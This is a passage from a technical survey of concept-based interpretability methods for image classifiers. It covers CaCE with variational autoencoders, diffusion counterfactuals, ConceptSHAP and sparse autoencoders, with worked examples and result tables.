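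With the last block alone, counting clusters works nearly as well as the original classifier, so the clusters preserve most of the information about the class. This doesn't prove that the network decides the same way, because a vote over clusters is a different calculation and could be right for different reasons. Adding earlier layers gives sharper maps but lowers accuracy on the birds by about another 22 points, presumably because early layers respond to edges and colours that many species share, which makes the vote less reliable.

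That result has some bearing on ECLAD, which also combines layers. A detailed mask may follow an object's outline closely because early layers respond to edges, even if the class score depends mostly on the coarser late layers. ECLAD does not use its clusters to predict anything, so this loss would not show up in its output.

### What the analyst still has to choose

Without SLIC, the analyst no longer has to choose a patch size, but other settings replace it, most visibly the number of concepts. ECLAD takes this number as an input, while MCD adds concepts until they reach a chosen completeness score. Too few clusters could merge pinholes with scratches, and too many could split scratches by their angle.

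Some methods do not require the analyst to set the number of clusters directly. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) merges similar activations step by step until the remaining groups are further apart than a threshold, which must still be chosen. It then counts the groups and runs k-means with that number. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022) uses a density-based algorithm, which looks for crowded regions. It acknowledges that no perfect clustering for concepts exists and recommends its output as a starting point for human exploration. Repeating the extraction with different settings would help show which concepts recur and deserve more weight.

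The choice of layer has a similar effect. Late layers tend to merge patterns, while early ones tend to separate them by appearance alone. CRAFT's step-by-step search and ECLAD's stacking both still require choosing which layers to include.

Each method also assumes a geometry. K-means treats concepts as compact, round clusters and assigns each activation to the nearest one. In the toy layer, a faint trace of rubber, (1, 0, 1), lies 2.8 away from a strong one, (3, 0, 3), but only 1.4 from a faint trace of metal, (0, 1, 1). A k-means method may therefore group the two faint traces together, even though the two rubber traces point in the same direction. NMF and MCD avoid this problem because they treat concepts as directions or subspaces, so a pattern's strength doesn't change which concept it belongs to. But they would miss a pattern that the network represents along a curve, and would probably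 report it as several concepts.

Activation maps are coarser than they look. Each location in ResNet-50's 7 by 7 final map covers a 32 by 32 pixel square, and enlarging the map smooths it without adding detail. A pinhole 7 pixels wide fills less than 4% of such a square. A highlighted area around it shows roughly where the network responded, but the engineer still has to look at the photograph to see what it responded to.

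## Autoencoders that generate images with and without a concept

To find out whether a classifier relies on pinholes, an engineer would ideally compare its scores for two photographs of the same casting, one with pinholes and one without. If the engineer blanks out the pinholes instead, a CNN may react to the blank itself. A generative model, a network trained to produce new images like those in a dataset, might be able to generate the missing photograph. Goyal, Feder and colleagues built their method on this idea in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019).

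Goyal and colleagues were mainly concerned about confounding. Suppose cars and bicycles often appear in the same training photographs, but a classifier recognises bicycles without relying on the cars. Editing the cars out would leave its "bicycle" score almost unchanged, yet a method that looks for patterns associated with high bicycle scores would still report cars as a reason for them. Goyal and colleagues consider explanations of a whole class more vulnerable to this than explanations of a single image, because class explanations summarise many images and so pick up whatever tends to occur together in them.

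### Variational autoencoders

An autoencoder's latent vector $z$ is the short list of numbers into which it compresses an image. In training, an ordinary autoencoder decodes only latent vectors that come from real images, so decoding an arbitrary $z$ may produce nonsense. The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced, is designed to make arbitrary vectors usable. For each latent number, its encoder produces a mean and a spread instead of a single value. The VAE draws $z$ at random from that distribution and passes it to the decoder. Training minimises

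$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid x)}\left[\log p(x \mid z)\right] + \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

Here $q(z \mid x)$ is the encoder's distribution for image $x$, $p(x \mid z)$ describes the decoder's output, and $p(z)$ is a fixed distribution, usually normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The first term is large when the reconstruction is poor. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution is from $p(z)$. For one latent number with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it equals $\frac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$, which is 0 when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, and about 0.82 when $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. Because this term keeps the codes of real images close to $p(z)$, decoding a $z$ drawn from $p(z)$ gives a fairly plausible new image.

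A conditional VAE also gives labels to the encoder and decoder. Goyal and colleagues supply the class label and a concept label, such as "vertical" and "red". Since the decoder receives these labels directly, $z$ does not need to encode them and can describe the rest of the image, such as the position and width of a bar. Changing only the concept label should then change only the concept. The method's reliability depends on this separation, but training does not guarantee it.

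### What setting a concept means

Goyal and colleagues treat an image as the result of a causal process in which objects, lighting and background cause the pixels, and the pixels cause the classifier's output. Setting a concept means fixing its value in this process and leaving everything else as it was. Selecting photographs with cars would also give more photographs with bicycles, whereas setting "car" to present adds a car whether or not there is a bicycle. The notation $do(C_0 = 1)$ for setting a concept comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality.

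The causal concept effect is the classifier's average output when the concept is set to present, minus its average output when the concept is set to absent:

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C_0, f) = \mathbb{E}_g\left[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 1)\right] - \mathbb{E}_g\left[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 0)\right]$$

$I$ is an image, $f$ is the classifier and $g$ is the process that generates the images. If $f$ gives the probability of a class, the effect lies between −1 and 1. The formula needs only the classifier's outputs, so unlike TCAV, it works on classifiers whose activations can't be inspected.

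The effect also depends on $g$. For the same classifier, a $g$ that pastes the same car into the same corner of every photograph could give a different effect from a more complicated $g$ that generates cars in the streets where they normally appear. Because the effect is an average, a concept that raises the score by 0.4 in half of the images and lowers it by 0.4 in the other half has an effect of zero.

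### Coloured bars

Goyal and colleagues illustrate the definition with images that each contain one bar. The class is the bar's orientation, horizontal or vertical, and the concept is its colour, red or green. They can redraw any bar in the other colour with the same position and width, so they can calculate the effect exactly.

When each class had equal numbers of red and green bars, colour had no effect, and TCAV gave it no importance. When 90% of the horizontal bars and only 10% of the vertical bars were red, a network trained on enough data still made the same prediction for a bar in either colour. The true effect of colour was therefore still zero, but its TCAV score was 1.0.

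Goyal and colleagues suggest that the strong correlation between colour and class probably misled TCAV. The CAV comes from a linear classifier trained to separate red bars from green ones using the network's activations. If the network has mostly discarded colour, the classifier's best remaining clue is orientation, which is right nine times out of ten. The CAV would then point largely along orientation, which the network does use. Repeating the test against many random sets probably wouldn't expose the error, because the CAV would point in the same wrong direction each time. Choosing concept images with equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars in each colour should help, but only an analyst who already suspected orientation would think to do it.

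A simpler baseline, which Goyal and colleagues call ConExp, has a more obvious flaw. It uses the same formula without the *do*, so it subtracts the average output for images that happen to be green from the average for images that happen to be red. If the classes are equally large and the classifier is perfect, the average probability of "horizontal" is 0.9 among red bars and 0.1 among green ones, so ConExp is 0.8. Any other accurate classifier would get about the same number, so ConExp describes the dataset more than the classifier.

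### Two ways to estimate the effect

Most images cannot be redrawn in another colour. Goyal and colleagues also doubt that standard statistical adjustment can correct for confounding, because nobody can list everything that occurs together with a concept in natural photographs. They instead use two versions of the conditional VAE to approximate the process that generates the images.

Dec-CaCE uses only the decoder. It draws a random $z$ and decodes it twice with the same class label, once with the concept label set to 1 and once with it set to 0. It gives both images to the classifier, subtracts the second output from the first and averages the differences over many draws.

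EncDec-CaCE starts from a real image. The encoder infers the latent distribution from the image and its labels, and the decoder redraws the image with the concept label flipped. The method compares the classifier's outputs for the original and redrawn images. In one example, a classifier was trained to tell women from men on a dataset in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. It gave a photograph of a person with glasses a probability of 0.88 for "woman" and the version without glasses 0.40, an effect of 0.48. Another classifier, trained on a dataset in which 60% of the women and 40% of the men wore glasses, gave 0.94 and 0.92 for a different pair, an effect of 0.02. Unlike Dec-CaCE, EncDec-CaCE can explain a chosen set of images, such as those the classifier got wrong.

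### How close the estimates came

Goyal and colleagues tested both versions on four datasets, varying how strongly the concept went together with the class:

- the bars, with a small network of three fully connected layers;
- Colored-MNIST, which contains handwritten digits in colours that partly depend on the digit, with a ResNet-100 network;
- COCO-Miniplaces, made by pasting a cut-out object, such as a dog, into photographs of bathrooms and showers, with a ResNet-50;
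- CelebA, photographs of celebrities' faces, with a ResNet-100 that classified the person as male or female and blonde hair as the concept.

They generated or edited the images in the first three datasets themselves, so they knew the true effect. For CelebA, their reference was the effect of edits made by StarGAN, another generative model, which can change hair colour realistically. The table shows how far the estimates were from the true or reference effect, averaged over the degrees of bias in each dataset.

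| Dataset | True or reference effect | Dec-CaCE, average error | EncDec-CaCE, average error | ConExp, average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 0.00–0.58 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Colored-MNIST | 0.06–0.09 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| COCO-Miniplaces | 0.13–0.69 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| CelebA, blonde hair | 0.05–0.52 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

The Colored-MNIST numbers look small because Goyal and colleagues averaged the absolute change over ten classes. This average cannot exceed 0.2, so an error of 0.06 is large.

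Dec-CaCE was the most dependable estimate, never more than 0.09 from the reference. It also distinguished cases that the baselines could not. With 60% of horizontal and 40% of vertical bars in red, colour had no effect on the classifier, and Dec-CaCE estimated 0.02, against 0.21 for ConExp and a TCAV score of 0.76. With 99% of horizontal and 1% of vertical bars in red, colour had a true effect of 0.58, and Dec-CaCE estimated 0.59, while ConExp and TCAV both gave 1.00. TCAV scores are on a different scale, where 0.5 is neutral, so their error can't be calculated as it is for the other methods in the table, but a score of 0.76 would still lead most readers to think that colour mattered.

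EncDec-CaCE was much less reliable. On COCO-Miniplaces its average error was larger than that of ConExp, which does not try to estimate causal effects. It did best on CelebA, but Goyal and colleagues calculated the reference value there in the same way, by comparing real photographs with StarGAN's edits of them. This favours EncDec-CaCE, and StarGAN may share some of the VAE's errors.

The datasets were also simpler than those in a real application. In COCO-Miniplaces, every object was the same size and in the same place. Goyal and colleagues chose the two scene classes that were easiest to confuse, because classifiers ignored the object when the classes were easy to tell apart. The results show that a VAE can recover an effect when it has one clearly visible concept to learn, but they are little evidence of how well it would work for scratches that vary in length, depth and position.

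### When the generator is at fault

The calculation produces a number for the classifier, but that number also depends on the VAE, so an error in the VAE can be mistaken for a fact about the classifier.

The VAE may fail to draw the concept. A pinhole covers so few pixels that leaving it out hardly affects the reconstruction error. If the decoder draws smooth metal under both labels, both images get the same score and the estimated effect is zero. An engineer might conclude that the classifier ignores pinholes, although neither image contained one.

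The decoder may instead change something else along with the concept. Goyal and colleagues mention a VAE that also draws cars when it is supposed to draw bicycles, because the two appear together in its training photographs. In the factory dataset from the SPACE experiments, where defective castings came from a different mould, a VAE might draw the yellow line of that mould whenever the label is "pinhole". The estimated effect of pinholes would then include the effect of the line, so the generator would reintroduce the confounding that CaCE is supposed to remove.

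Giving the decoder the class label as well helps, because it can then learn from exceptions, such as the 10% of horizontal bars that are green. This only works if the data contain some exceptions, as they did even under the strongest bias in the experiments, 99% against 1%. If every defective casting has the line and no sound one does, the data contain no defective casting without the line, so the decoder's image of one is a guess.

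Blur particularly affects EncDec-CaCE because the method compares a sharp photograph with a generated image. In the glasses example, if the classifier had given 0.70 to a redrawn version that still had glasses, 0.18 of the 0.48 would come from the redrawing and 0.30 from removing the glasses. Blur can also make an effect look too small. If colour alone moves a classifier's output from 0.1 to 0.9, but every redrawn image gets 0.5, the measured difference is 0.4 in either direction, half the true effect of 0.8.

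When both classes of the bars and scenes had a strong bias, EncDec-CaCE estimated 43% to 55% of the true effect, while Dec-CaCE came close to the true effect with the same kind of VAE. The mismatch between real and generated images is therefore a likely cause of the underestimate, though the experiments do not isolate it. Redrawing each image twice, with and without the concept, and comparing the two versions would remove most of the mismatch. But the classifier would then receive only generated images, as it does in Dec-CaCE, and these may be out of distribution.

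Goyal and colleagues propose two checks on the estimated effect of a concept. The first treats the class label itself as the concept, which should have a large effect if the classifier is accurate. On Colored-MNIST the estimate was 0.152, not far from the maximum of 0.2. The second adds a meaningless label to a random half of the images. This label should have no effect, and the estimate was 0.003. They stress that failing a check suggests the estimate is badly wrong, but passing does not prove it right. The second check is particularly weak evidence against confounding, because a random label is not correlated with anything that the VAE could mistake for it. The quality of the VAE matters even if it passes. A VAE with convolutional layers came 8–49% closer to the true effect than one with only fully connected layers.

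CaCE further assumes that the concept is labelled in the VAE's training images. CelebA comes with labels for glasses and hair colour, but a factory would have to label the yellow line in its own images. CaCE also assumes that each concept can change without changing the others. Goyal and colleagues concede that this may fail when concepts exclude each other. For example, giving a bald person blonde hair also removes the baldness.

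### Finding binary concepts without labels

In *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation*, Tran, Akimoto and colleagues (2021) remove the need for labels by training the VAE to find concepts that affect the classifier. They want explanations such as "this letter is an E because it has a bottom stroke and a middle stroke and no right stroke".

Their VAE has a switch $\gamma_i$ for each concept, which is either 0 or 1, and a number $\alpha_i$ for variations within the concept, such as the length of the stroke. The decoder receives the product $\gamma_i \alpha_i$, so switching a concept off removes its variations too. The VAE always keeps $\alpha_i$ at 0.5 or more, so that a concept that is on differs clearly from one that is off. Other latent numbers describe the whole letter, for example its slant. Training minimises

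$$\mathcal{L}(X) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VAE}}(x) + \lambda_R\,\mathcal{L}_R(x)\right] - \lambda_{CE}\, I(\gamma; Y)$$

The last term rewards a large mutual information $I(\gamma; Y)$ between the switches $\gamma$ and the classifier's output $Y$, which measures how much information the switches give about the output. A single switch that is on half the time and always determines whether the output is E or F has a mutual information of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, with the output, while a switch that changes only the slant has none.

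The term $\mathcal{L}_R$ keeps the concepts readable by penalising switches that change many pixels and, for greyscale images, switches that add ink in some places and remove it in others. Without it, one switch turned the digits 4, 7 and 9 into a 1. This had a large effect on the classifier but did not explain how the classifier recognises a 1. With the penalty, the VAE learned a concept for the top stroke that distinguishes a 7 from a 1.

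On the letters A to F, the VAE found three concepts: the bottom, middle and right strokes. Removing the bottom stroke from an E changed the classifier's prediction to F, removing the middle stroke changed it to C, and adding a right stroke changed it to B. An earlier method by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, which uses continuous latent variables, mixed these strokes together. Lowering the variable with the strongest effect turned one D into a B and another into a C.

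Tran and colleagues also drop the usual assumption that latent numbers are independent. Strokes occur together in letters, so assuming independence gives weight to combinations that are rare in the data. They instead estimate how often each combination occurs. Over ten runs, assuming independence sometimes gave high mutual information even though flipping the switches rarely changed the prediction. The two measures agreed better when the researchers used the estimated frequencies. When they left out the causal term, they found no concepts with a causal influence.

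The method has so far worked on small greyscale images of letters, digits and clothes, with only a few classes. Its calculation covers every combination of switches, so three concepts require 8 combinations and twenty require more than a million. The explanations also describe the classifier's output for reconstructions. If the VAE reconstructs an E badly and the classifier labels it an F, the analysis counts it as an F.

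*Latent Space Explanation by Intervention* (Gat, Lorberbom and colleagues) uses a VAE with discrete latent variables to alter a hidden layer of the classifier until the predicted class changes. A second model then generates images of what the layer encoded before and after the change. *Combining an Autoencoder and a Variational Autoencoder* (Utkin, Drobintsev and colleagues, 2021) explains a prediction by combining a VAE with a standard autoencoder, which reconstructs the images and produces hidden vectors.

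### Giving credit to latent units

Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting auto-encoders and segmentation methods for middle-level explanations of image classification systems*, place a trained decoder in front of the classifier, forming one network that takes a latent vector and returns class scores. Instead of flipping a concept, they use a saliency method to trace a score back past the pixels to the latent numbers. They call these numbers middle-level features because they are meant to be easier to interpret than pixels.

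The decoder $D$ does not reproduce the image exactly, so a fixed layer adds back what is missing. For an image $x$ with latent vector $h = E(x)$, where $E$ is the encoder and $M$ the classifier, the combined network computes

$$M\big(D(h) + r\big), \qquad r = x - D(E(x))$$

Adding the residual $r$ restores the original image, so the classifier gives its original score, without the blur that affects EncDec-CaCE. But the latent numbers can receive credit only for what the decoder can draw. If the VAE smooths over a pinhole, the pinhole is in $r$ and no latent number represents it, even if the classifier's decision depends on it entirely.

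Apicella and colleagues tested the method on a VGG-16 network that classified photographs of faces as male or female, using a VAE with ten latent numbers. To find out what the two most relevant numbers represented, they varied them and looked at the decoded faces, where hair length and style seemed to change. The numbers are unlabelled, so someone has to judge what each one represents, and one number may well alter several things at once.

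The same framework works with other decoders. One adds up the segments of the photograph, each with a weight of 1, so the method assigns credit to segments. A hierarchical version adds large segments made of smaller ones, so a user can look at a region and then at its details. When the network classified one dog as a poodle, the relevant segments included a wig the dog was wearing.

In a test on 100 photographs, Apicella and colleagues replaced segments with random noise, starting with the most relevant, and averaged the drop in the class score. The drop was 0.73 for the hierarchical version, 0.60 for the plain segments and 0.04 for LIME. The size of these drops is hard to interpret because noise is as unfamiliar to a CNN as grey or black squares, but the first two are much larger than LIME's. The drop for the VAE was about 0.60, but Apicella and colleagues warn against comparing it with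 the others, because changing one latent number can change the whole image, while replacing a segment changes only that segment.

Apicella and colleagues consider it an advantage that their features do not come from the classifier, because concepts taken from a network may be too closely tied to it to explain it. Boubekki and Clemmensen object to this same independence from the classifier in superpixels.

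### Diffusion models in place of the VAE

Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, note that VAEs tend to produce blurry images and that generative adversarial networks, the family to which StarGAN belongs, are often unstable to train. Diffusion models now produce better images with more stable training. They learn to reverse a process that adds random noise to an image:

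$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the original image, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ increases. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.25$, each pixel is half its original value plus 0.87 times the noise. A network learns to predict the noise so that it can be removed step by step. To edit a photograph, a method adds enough noise to erase some detail, then removes the noise while steering the result towards a different class. The result is called a counterfactual image because it shows how the photograph would have to look for the classifier to predict a different class.

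Steering is the difficult part. A classifier that steers has to work on the noisy intermediate images, which ordinary classifiers don't do well. An earlier method, DiME, instead estimates a clean image at every step, and needs about 1,800 steps per picture. Small, invisible changes can also flip many classifiers' predictions, so a method that only looks for a small change with a large effect may find one of these instead of an explanation. Classifiers trained to resist these changes give more meaningful pictures but are often less accurate.

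Oueslati and colleagues avoid the noisy-image problem by building the classifier into the diffusion model. Their method, C-VCE, puts a layer of named concepts inside the network that removes the noise. When a user switches a concept on or off, the model redraws the image, using a mask to limit the changes to the most relevant regions. On CelebA and other benchmarks, they report that C-VCE changed the prediction at least as often as methods that need a separate classifier for noisy images, and that its images stayed closer to the originals and had fewer distortions.

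C-VCE generates better pictures than CaCE, but it explains the classifier inside its own generator, so a factory couldn't use it to learn why its existing CNN rejected a casting. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) keeps the classifier separate from the generator. Its method uses visual explanation algorithms to choose the region to change, prunes the gradients of an adversarial attack on the classifier, and uses a latent diffusion model, which works on compressed images, to turn the result into a realistic picture. According to the paper, this works for arbitrary classifiers and doesn't need a second classifier trained to resist attacks.

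Both methods look for a small change that flips one decision, whereas CaCE measures the average effect of a given concept, which may be too small to flip any decision. A diffusion model could also generate image pairs for CaCE, and sharper images should reduce errors from blur and missing detail. They would not remove the confounding, because a diffusion model learns from the same biased photographs.

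Oueslati and colleagues list among C-VCE's strengths that it respects the correlations between features. This makes an edited face more believable, but it conflicts with the definition of setting a concept. If switching on "blonde hair" also adds make-up because the two often occur together in the training photographs, the picture may look natural, but the change in the classifier's score will not be the effect of the hair alone.

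## Autoencoders trained on a classifier's activations

A VAE cannot measure the effect of pinholes if it fails to draw them. An autoencoder that reconstructs the classifier's activations avoids this problem because it doesn't generate images. It takes the vector that the classifier computes for one image location or a whole image, and outputs an approximation of that vector. The numbers it computes between input and output are the candidate concepts. If a classifier responds strongly to pinholes, they change some of its activation vectors a lot, even if they cover few pixels.

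Working with activations also ties the concepts to one classifier. A VAE trained only on photographs of castings would learn the same latent variables whichever classifier was being explained, even one that ignores pinholes. An autoencoder trained on activations can find only what the classifier has encoded. The rest of the network can process the autoencoder's output directly, so an analyst can remove a concept from the activation and see how the class score changes without generating an image. However, these concepts are not images, so the analyst has to work out what each one means from the photographs that activate it.

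### PACE: one autoencoder per class

An early method of this kind, *PACE* (Posthoc Architecture-Agnostic Concept Extractor; Kamakshi, Gupta and Krishnan, 2021), trains a separate autoencoder for every class. According to Gupta and Narayanan, it uses a convolution to produce a map of embeddings and compares this map with a set of concept vectors. It outputs smaller regions of the image that are relevant to the classifier's prediction.

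PACE looks for concepts that distinguish a class from the others, unlike ACE, which also returned asphalt as a concept for police vans. *FICNN* (2023), a framework for comparing interpretation methods, points out that PACE learns from the images of all classes and needs no labels beyond the class of each image.

Kamakshi and colleagues applied PACE to two CNN architectures trained on photographs of animals and birds. In their experiments with human participants, over 72% of the extracted concepts were interpretable. The rest could be errors of the method or patterns that people don't recognise. Training one autoencoder per class also takes a lot of computation with 1,000 classes and, as in ACE, classes may have separate versions of a shared concept.

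### ConceptSHAP: concepts that preserve accuracy

*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) addresses a gap in TCAV and ACE. Ten concepts may all have high TCAV scores and still leave most of the classifier's behaviour unexplained. The paper therefore examines how well the classifier could do using only the concepts.

Their method splits the network into two parts. The first produces an activation map with a vector $\phi(x_t)$ at each of $T$ locations, and the second, $h$, turns the map into class probabilities. For each of $m$ concept vectors $c_j$, the method computes the dot product $\phi(x_t) \cdot c_j$ at every location and sets it to zero if it is below a threshold, because a small product means only that the concept is absent. The rescaled products are the concept scores $v_c(x)$. In VGG-16, the last activation map has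 49 locations with 512 numbers each, so ten concepts would reduce 25,088 numbers to 490.

A small network $g$ then expands the concept scores into a full activation map, and $h$ classifies the result. This has the shape of an autoencoder with a narrow code, although its training aims to preserve the correct class, not the activation itself. The completeness score measures how much accuracy survives:

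$$\eta = \frac{\max_g P\left[y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v_c(x)))\right] - a_r}{P\left[y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\right] - a_r}$$

Here $y$ is the true class, $f$ is the original classifier and $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. If a 50-class classifier is right 90% of the time, and 81% of the time when given only the concepts, completeness is (0.81 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02) ≈ 0.90. MCD also has a completeness score, but it measures the share of the classifier's weights that the concepts cover.

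Training looks for the concept vectors and the network $g$ that maximise

$$\log P\left[h_y(g(v_c(x)))\right] + \lambda_1 \frac{\sum_{k}\sum_{x_t \in T_k} \phi(x_t)\cdot c_k}{mK} - \lambda_2 \frac{\sum_{j \neq k} c_j \cdot c_k}{m(m-1)}$$

The first term rewards correct classification. The second makes each concept $k$ resemble the $K$ image patches closest to it, which form the set $T_k$. The last term pushes different concepts apart.

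Yeh and colleagues then divide the credit for completeness among the concepts with Shapley values, which come from game theory. A concept's score, called ConceptSHAP, is the amount by which adding it raises completeness, averaged over all the orders in which the concepts could be added:

$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{c_i\}} \frac{(m - |S| - 1)!\,|S|!}{m!}\left[\eta(S \cup \{c_i\}) - \eta(S)\right]$$

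Suppose wheels alone give a completeness of 0.6, lettering alone gives 0.4 and both together give 0.8. Wheels add 0.6 if they come first and 0.4 if they come second, so their score is the average, 0.5. Lettering adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its score is 0.3. The scores always sum to the completeness of both concepts together, which is 0.8 here.

Like CRAFT's Sobol indices, this measure can detect concepts that matter only in combination, which TCAV can miss. If a class depends on exactly one of two features being present, and each is present half the time, knowing only one of them doesn't help predict the class. Each concept alone then has a completeness of 0 and the two together have a completeness of 1, so each gets a score of 0.5.

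Yeh and colleagues tested the method on synthetic images containing up to 15 shapes, of which only five determined the labels. Twenty participants looked at the patches closest to each extracted concept and chose the shape that the patches had in common. They identified all five relevant shapes from ConceptSHAP's patches, compared with 3.9 on average for PCA, 3.8 for k-means and 3.0 for a version of ACE that used the same patches. ConceptSHAP has an advantage in this comparison because its training uses the labels. K-means and PCA use only the activations, and nothing in those methods would favour the five relevant shapes over the other ten.

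Yeh and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 50 kinds of animals, using an Inception-V3 network that was 90% accurate. The method returned 70 concepts, or 53 after they removed near-duplicates. One concept showed grass and was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, which is a useful warning because grass is not part of any of these animals. Completeness was also higher than for the other methods they tested, as expected, because only ConceptSHAP optimises it.

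ConceptSHAP measures a concept's share of the accuracy, which may differ from how strongly the concept moves the output. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a CNN that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Adding phrases from one negative concept to the reviews lowered the average score from 0.52 to 0.10, while phrases from a second negative concept lowered it only to 0.36. Yet the second concept had a higher ConceptSHAP value (0.31 against 0.28). Yeh and colleagues suggest that the second concept helped with mildly negative reviews that the stronger one missed.

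A more serious problem is that completeness uses the true class $y$, so concepts score higher when they predict the correct class, even for images the original classifier got wrong. Someone trying to explain the classifier's mistakes would want concepts that reproduce them. Replacing $y$ with the classifier's own prediction would correct this.

Completeness also doesn't measure whether a concept causes the classifier's output. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that for one yes-or-no concept and two classes, the accuracy term in the score depends only on how well the concept predicts that output. If a classifier rejects 90% of castings with a yellow line and 10% of those without, the line scores 0.9 before the correction for guessing, whether the classifier uses the line or only the pinholes that accompany it. Confounding can therefore make completeness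 scores misleading, much as it does TCAV scores.

### How sparse autoencoders work

ConceptSHAP compresses the activations into a few concepts, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) expands them into a much larger set of units, of which only a few are active at a time. SAEs are used because a single channel in a network often responds to several unrelated patterns. One explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more patterns than it has channels by giving each pattern its own direction in the activation space. These directions overlap, and an SAE is meant to separate them.

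Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, uses the basic form. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer vector $z$ with one entry per unit, and the decoder reconstructs $x$ from $z$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the concept vector of one unit, and together the columns form the dictionary. Training minimises

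$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(\hat{x}, x) + \lambda\,\mathrm{mean}(|z|)$$

The first term is the average squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, discourages large or numerous activations, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest entries of $z$.

Suppose a layer has two channels and the dictionary contains the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first vector plus 4 times the second, but it is also 5 times the third. Both reconstructions are perfect, so their reconstruction errors are equal, but the L1 penalty is lower for the second because its only coefficient is 5, while those of the first add up to 7. A TopK SAE with $K = 1$ can only reconstruct the activation perfectly by using the third vector. The best reconstruction from either of the others is (0, 4), which has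 a squared error of 9.

In this example, the encoder can't find the sparse answer just by taking the dot product of the activation with each dictionary vector. The results are 3, 4 and 5, so all three units fire and the reconstruction is (6, 8), twice what it should be. Training has to find weights that keep the first two units off for this activation but let them fire for others. *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025) considers the SAE's two layers a limit on how accurately it can do this, and proposes a CNN with built-in sparsity instead.

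A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have thousands of units covering all classes, whereas CRAFT's matrix factorisation uses 25 concepts for one class. The SAE's encoder computes the concept weights for a new image in one step.

### From units to aircraft parts

Most published work on SAEs for images uses vision transformers, so Sharma's study of a CNN classifier is valuable. The network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, sorted photographs into 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Before its final averaging step, it produces an activation map with a vector of 768 numbers at each of 49 locations. Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 units on these vectors. The SAE explained 99.78% of the variance in activations from the test images.

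To find out what a unit represents, Sharma looked at the 50 test patches that activated it most. One unit responded mainly to the struts between the wings of biplanes, another to the windows of commercial airliners and another to the cockpits of old warplanes. No unit was perfectly consistent. For example, a unit for rear landing gear also responded to engines. Sharma treats all of these names as approximate.

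All 50 patches for the landing-gear unit came from the Boeing 737 family, so the unit might represent landing gear, the 737 or some detail that 737s share in this part of the fuselage. The test set has about 14 images per family on average, so several patches probably came from the same photograph. This makes them weaker evidence than patches from 50 different photographs would be.

Sharma then tested whether the classifier uses what each unit represents, for eight units chosen by hand. In the first test, Sharma blurred the patch where the unit was most active, or the 3 by 3 block of patches around it. In the second, Sharma set the unit to zero, decoded the remaining units into an activation and let the classifier finish its calculation. The controls blurred a random patch or set a random unit to zero. The table gives averages over the eight units.

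| Change | Drop in the logit of the correct class | Drop for the random control | Predictions that changed | Predictions that changed for the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur one patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Blur a 3 by 3 block | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22.0% | 4.5% |
| Set the unit to zero at one location | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Set the unit to zero everywhere | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |

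The blurring results suggest that the units locate important regions. However, a random patch may contain sky, so the difference could partly reflect the importance of the aircraft as a whole. Random patches from elsewhere on the aircraft would be a stricter control.

Setting a unit to zero tests the concept more directly, but it had almost no effect. Doing this at a single location is bound to have a somewhat weak effect, because the next step averages 49 locations. But the effect was still small when Sharma removed the unit everywhere. Sharma suggests that the evidence for each family is spread over many units, so the others compensate when one is missing, and proposes removing groups of related units. The regions may also matter for reasons that the chosen unit doesn't capture.

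Setting random units to zero is a weak control. Most units in an SAE are inactive at any given location, so a random unit was probably already zero. Picking random units from the active ones would show whether the selected units matter more than others.

*SALVE* (2025) applies an SAE to a vision transformer and to another CNN, a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For the ResNet, it uses the vector that remains after the final averaging over positions, so each unit describes the whole image and has no location. *SALVE* averages each unit's activation over the images of a class, ranks the units by this average, and then uses them to guide changes to the classifier's weights. Averaging over images filters out noise, but it gives a low rank to a unit that responds strongly to only a few images of the class, so rare cues can be missed, as in ACE.

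### Scoring units against human concepts

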